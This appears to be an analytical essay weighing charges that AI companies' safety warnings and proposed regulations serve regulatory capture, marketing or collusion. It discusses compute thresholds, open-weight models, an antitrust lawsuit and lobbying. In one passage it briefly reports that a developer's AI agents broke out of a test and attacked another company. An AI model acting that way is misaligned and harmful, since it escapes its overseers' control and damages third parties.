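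The training delays that Anthropic and OpenAI announced are better evidence of sincerity than essays, because they slowed the companies in a close race. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. However, Sacks offers a commercial explanation for this kind of caution. He argues that a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack could face huge liability claims, and that customers want models that behave predictably, so after the attack on Hugging Face it was "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability. A purely selfish company might also have delayed its models.

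A pretender would find some other conduct harder to imitate. For example, a company could:

- publish the test result that would make it stop training, and let an outside body decide whether a model had produced it
- promise to stop if named competitors did, although antitrust law might make this risky without government approval
- lobby for a bill that would let regulators halt its own most profitable model
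- let its staff criticise it in public without asking permission

Anthropic's old pledge was a version of the first, as is OpenAI's rule on models with critical cyberattack abilities, but the companies kept the decision for themselves. Amodei has asked for a power to block models, and Anthropic could prove the most by how it acts on that proposal. If a bill containing that power reaches a vote and the company's lobbyists try to weaken it, his essays will look much less sincere.

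### Whether the warnings are advertising

Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power to customers. Sacks said in May 2025 that Anthropic repeatedly grabbed headlines with the most sensational version of a legitimate concern. He accepted that AI could grow beyond human control but thought the company was exaggerating the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026).

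The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a newsletter article hostile to Anthropic, gives an example. Dean Ball, before he joined OpenAI, and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden, argued in the New York Times that Congress should require independent audits of AI developers. Their main evidence was Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model had found thousands of critical security flaws. The article disclosed that Buchanan advises Anthropic. The newsletter is right that readers should consider this, but the software's maintainers can check whether the flaws are real.

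The advertising theory explains warnings about AI's power much better than warnings about losing control of it. A bank might buy a model because it finds security flaws that people miss, but it is unlikely to buy one because the developer's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Disclosing such an attack brought OpenAI questions from Congress and a Senate investigation.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt the theory. If companies wanted to spread fear as marketing, they would encourage their staff to voice their fears. He says they discourage it instead, mostly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried employees keep resigning in order to speak. Robert O'Callahan, who had signed the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 red lines call, recently resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster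 and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

This is good evidence that the employees are sincere, but weaker evidence that the companies are, because a company that used fear as marketing would still want to control what its staff said.

### How rules can protect large companies

The best-known version of the capture charge is about the cost of compliance. Sacks argues that better-funded AI companies could absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than smaller ones. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) calls audits "fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot".

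Suppose complying with a law costs every company $50 million a year. The table shows the burden on companies of different sizes, with and without an exemption for those with revenue below $500 million, the threshold in Illinois's SB 315.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 0 |
| $400 million | 12.5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 8.3% | 8.3% |
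| $5 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without an exemption, the law would ruin many small companies and barely affect the largest. If the smallest companies were exempt, they would pay nothing, and the claim that audits would crush startups would no longer hold. But companies just above the threshold, which are the most likely to become serious competitors, would still pay about 80 times as large a share of their revenue as the largest company. A company just below the threshold, with revenue of $499 million, would also have a reason to delay growing or to sell itself to a larger rival. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by phasing in the duties or by tying the cost to company size.

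A revenue exemption also leaves a safety gap, because a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train an extremely capable model and have no obligations under the law. Legislators can close this gap with a threshold based on computing power, but the law could then cover small companies again.

Executives have sometimes admitted that regulation favours their companies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that a larger company like his "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, and that a new company might find this harder, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026). He was then preparing to accept regulation of social media, but in 2026 he is the most prominent chief executive arguing against tight control of AI.

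### Which companies the executives' proposals would cover

Amodei wrote in November that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", but he did not say how large a frontier company is. In June he had proposed mandatory testing for models above a threshold of computing power, without saying what the threshold should be. Altman and Greg Brockman's November essay contains no threshold for which companies it covers, though OpenAI's 2023 post on superintelligence would have exempted less capable models from licences and audits.

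On 30 November Sacks wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, classed as "frontier" any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to the copy of his post in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). He put today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, and pointed out that California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

A rough calculation shows who could afford such models. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

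- A model trained with 10²⁵ operations needs about 7 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million.
- At 10²⁶ operations, the bill is about $140 million.
- At 10²⁷, it is about $1.4 billion.

Sacks has found a gap between Amodei's essay and the company's draft. On his figures, the draft would reach well beyond the largest companies, because a startup with good investors could pay $14 million for training. If compliance really cost $50 million, it would cost more than three times as much as the training.

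The gap doesn't prove that Anthropic chose the number to hurt competitors. The European Union uses the same threshold, as do Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in their bill to ban superintelligence, and none of them has an obvious reason to protect Anthropic. The company answers charges of capture by pointing to the exemptions for smaller developers in laws it has supported. Anthropic could settle the matter most simply by publishing a new draft with a higher threshold, a revenue exemption or both.

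The FRONTIER Act shows that Congress can write a bill aimed at the largest AI companies. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the act's full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI.

### Who controls the regulator

Companies can also benefit by influencing the agency that enforces the rules. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in its 40 years. Amodei instead compares his proposed regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration, which mainly certifies that aircraft are safe rather than deciding which airlines can compete.

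Safety regulators can rely too heavily on the companies they oversee, though. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work. An underfunded AI regulator could likewise end up relying on AI companies' employees to assess their own companies' systems.

Kahn (2026) replied to Sacks in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that licensing does not necessarily lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks had also predicted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He expected companies to wait so long for approval that China would win the race. This complaint about delay is different from his complaint about capture, since a long queue would hold up Anthropic's models too.

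Sacks has a stronger point about who would inspect the companies. He says METR, the nonprofit that Amodei proposed as an embedded evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". AI safety is a small field where people share employers, funders and friends, so some ties are hard to avoid. But an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill might hesitate to report damaging findings. In November Amodei said evaluators could come directly from the government or from organisations it licenses. If the government also chose and paid them, Anthropic would have less influence over who inspected it.

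In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. The method of industry influence they mentioned most often was agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about. By this standard, a voluntary accord that lets companies regulate themselves is better evidence of capture than a law that could stop them from training a model.

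According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are generally wary of the industry. His argument is a good reply to critics of Amodei's essays, but not to critics of the draft bill, which Anthropic circulated privately until it leaked.

Regulation can also help both large companies and the public. Chicago's big meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to them, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. In 1906 they persuaded Congress to keep paying the inspectors with taxpayers' money, while smaller packers had to meet the same rules. The newsletter treats this as a simple case of capture, but consumers also had good reason to want meat inspected.

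### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 the argument about competition turned to open-weight models. On 24 July, 235 companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter organised by Microsoft. According to Willison, the signers included Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI signed later. They argued that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and create single points of failure, and that open models let many researchers find and fix faults.

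Anthropic did not sign the letter, which defended distillation as a normal technique. It replied three days later that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but it wanted the government to crack down on large-scale distillation.

Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting to stifle competition. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he objected to calling Chinese open models "tainted" by intellectual property theft because American companies build on them. Thinking Machines and the coding startup Cursor, for example, had started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. If such models became legally risky, these companies might have to pay a closed developer instead.

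Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells access to closed models and free alternatives limit what it can charge. Companies on the other side have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them computers.

The safety problem exists regardless of who profits. If a regulator finds a dangerous fault in a closed model, it can order the company to switch the model off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copies may be on thousands of computers that no regulator can reach, and users can remove the safeguards. Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent the catastrophes it might cause. This seems right for models dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. For weaker models, the letter's arguments about competition and outside scrutiny are much stronger, so a high threshold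 for restrictions would answer many of its signers' concerns.

OpenAI's signature counts against the claim that the leading companies are working together to suppress open models. OpenAI sells closed models, as Anthropic does, but it joined the companies on the other side.

### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

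The plaintiffs allege an agreement made largely on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they also cite the July letter as a sign that talks had begun months earlier. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

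The companies did not immediately respond, and there were no reports of a ruling by early December.

The plaintiffs describe the harm customers can suffer when competitors agree to hold back a product, which is much like the harm from an agreement to raise prices. If two companies each plan to release a better model in March but agree to wait until June, a subscriber who pays $20 a month spends $60 on an older model that competition would have replaced.

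There is little public evidence of an agreement. Altman promised to admit evaluators, Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and nobody named a speed, a date or a model to delay. Companies can publicly agree with each other's opinions without making a deal. They also kept competing, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by 19 November. Private messages could still reveal an agreement if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to see them.

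### Why companies want an antitrust waiver

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Companies that agreed to delay their models would risk a court treating an AI safety argument the same way.

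Amodei acknowledged the problem in September. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work on safety.

They may both be right, because they were talking about different steps. OpenAI can let evaluators into its offices without making a deal with Anthropic. But if the two companies agreed on the most capable model either could train before June, they would be limiting what they sell. The shared limits on superintelligence that OpenAI proposed in November could raise this problem if companies adopted them by agreement.

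The White House accord does not seem to solve the antitrust problem. None of its four commitments is an antitrust exemption, and a voluntary accord cannot change a law that Congress passed. Even if the Justice Department decided not to prosecute the companies, their subscribers could still sue.

A law that ordered every company to slow down would largely avoid the collusion problem, because the companies would be following a government order rather than an agreement with each other. So would a treaty that Congress put into American law. The collusion charge is therefore stronger against private agreements than against binding limits. The capture charge is stronger against binding limits, because a company can burden its rivals much more easily with a law than with a voluntary agreement. Someone who rejects both private agreements and new laws is left with Sacks's answer, that each company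 should slow down on its own.

### What the companies lobby and pay for

Anthropic's support for state laws is fairly consistent with its warnings. Amodei wrote in June that the company had helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. These laws mainly require AI companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, which would rarely slow them down.

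Anthropic's record in Washington is more mixed. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz judged the leaked draft bill similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker, and thought Anthropic's first explanations made matters worse. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei called for stronger powers and proposed keeping companies liable for harm. His position on liability counts against the capture charge, because a company using regulation to shield itself would want protection from lawsuits. Townhall had criticised his September essay for leaving liability out.

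OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but has moved closer to supporting binding rules. On 9 September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone News. His statement was more specific than Altman and Brockman's November essay.

OpenAI's leadership looks worse on political donations. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political action committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The committee favours a single national framework over separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Although Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, helping to campaign against the sponsor of a modest safety law leaves him poorly placed to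 say that society must limit superintelligence.

Anthropic backed the other side. In February 2026, the month it dropped its pause pledge, it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's own proposals on model testing and lost jobs. These sums date from before the midterms and are not election totals, but they show that people at the two companies were funding opposite campaigns, which is hard to reconcile with a single industry plan to capture the regulator.

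Critics also point to Anthropic's investors. Townhall says that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. He would gain if the resulting rules protected Anthropic, but he was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so protecting his investment cannot have been his original purpose.

A Senate bill may soon provide a better test of the companies' intentions. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that before the midterms, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies appeal in federal court. The bill would give Amodei part of what he asked for, though he also wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use.

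### Why the charges fall differently on employees

Most employees cannot stop their company from training a model, so critics who call them hypocrites say they should resign, and some have. Those who stay still profit from the work, even if they sign a letter calling for limits. But an engineer doesn't decide whether the company breaks a promise or lists on the stock market.

The capture charge fits employees even less well. They generally don't write draft bills or choose what lobbyists ask for, and in 2024 dozens of them supported SB 1047 while their companies opposed it. The July letter didn't call for licences or audits that could keep out startups. But OpenAI helped shape its wording, as Axios reported, so the company's interests may have influenced what its staff signed.

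Critics have nevertheless tried to present Jacob Coxon's resignation as part of an effort at regulatory capture. Townhall notes that he took a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, that groups linked to another Anthropic investor spread his resignation thread, and that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted it. The timing suggests that he planned the publicity with a reporter, which is normal for someone seeking attention for a cause, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic planned it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had little to gain from a researcher accusing it of gambling with people's lives, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving.

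How plausible the collusion charge is depends on the signer's job. Hundreds of the July signers had no power to delay a model. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen help decide what OpenAI trains, and Amodei runs Anthropic, so a private understanding between them could affect subscribers. But their signatures on a public letter to the US government are poor evidence of such an understanding, since the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for regulation.
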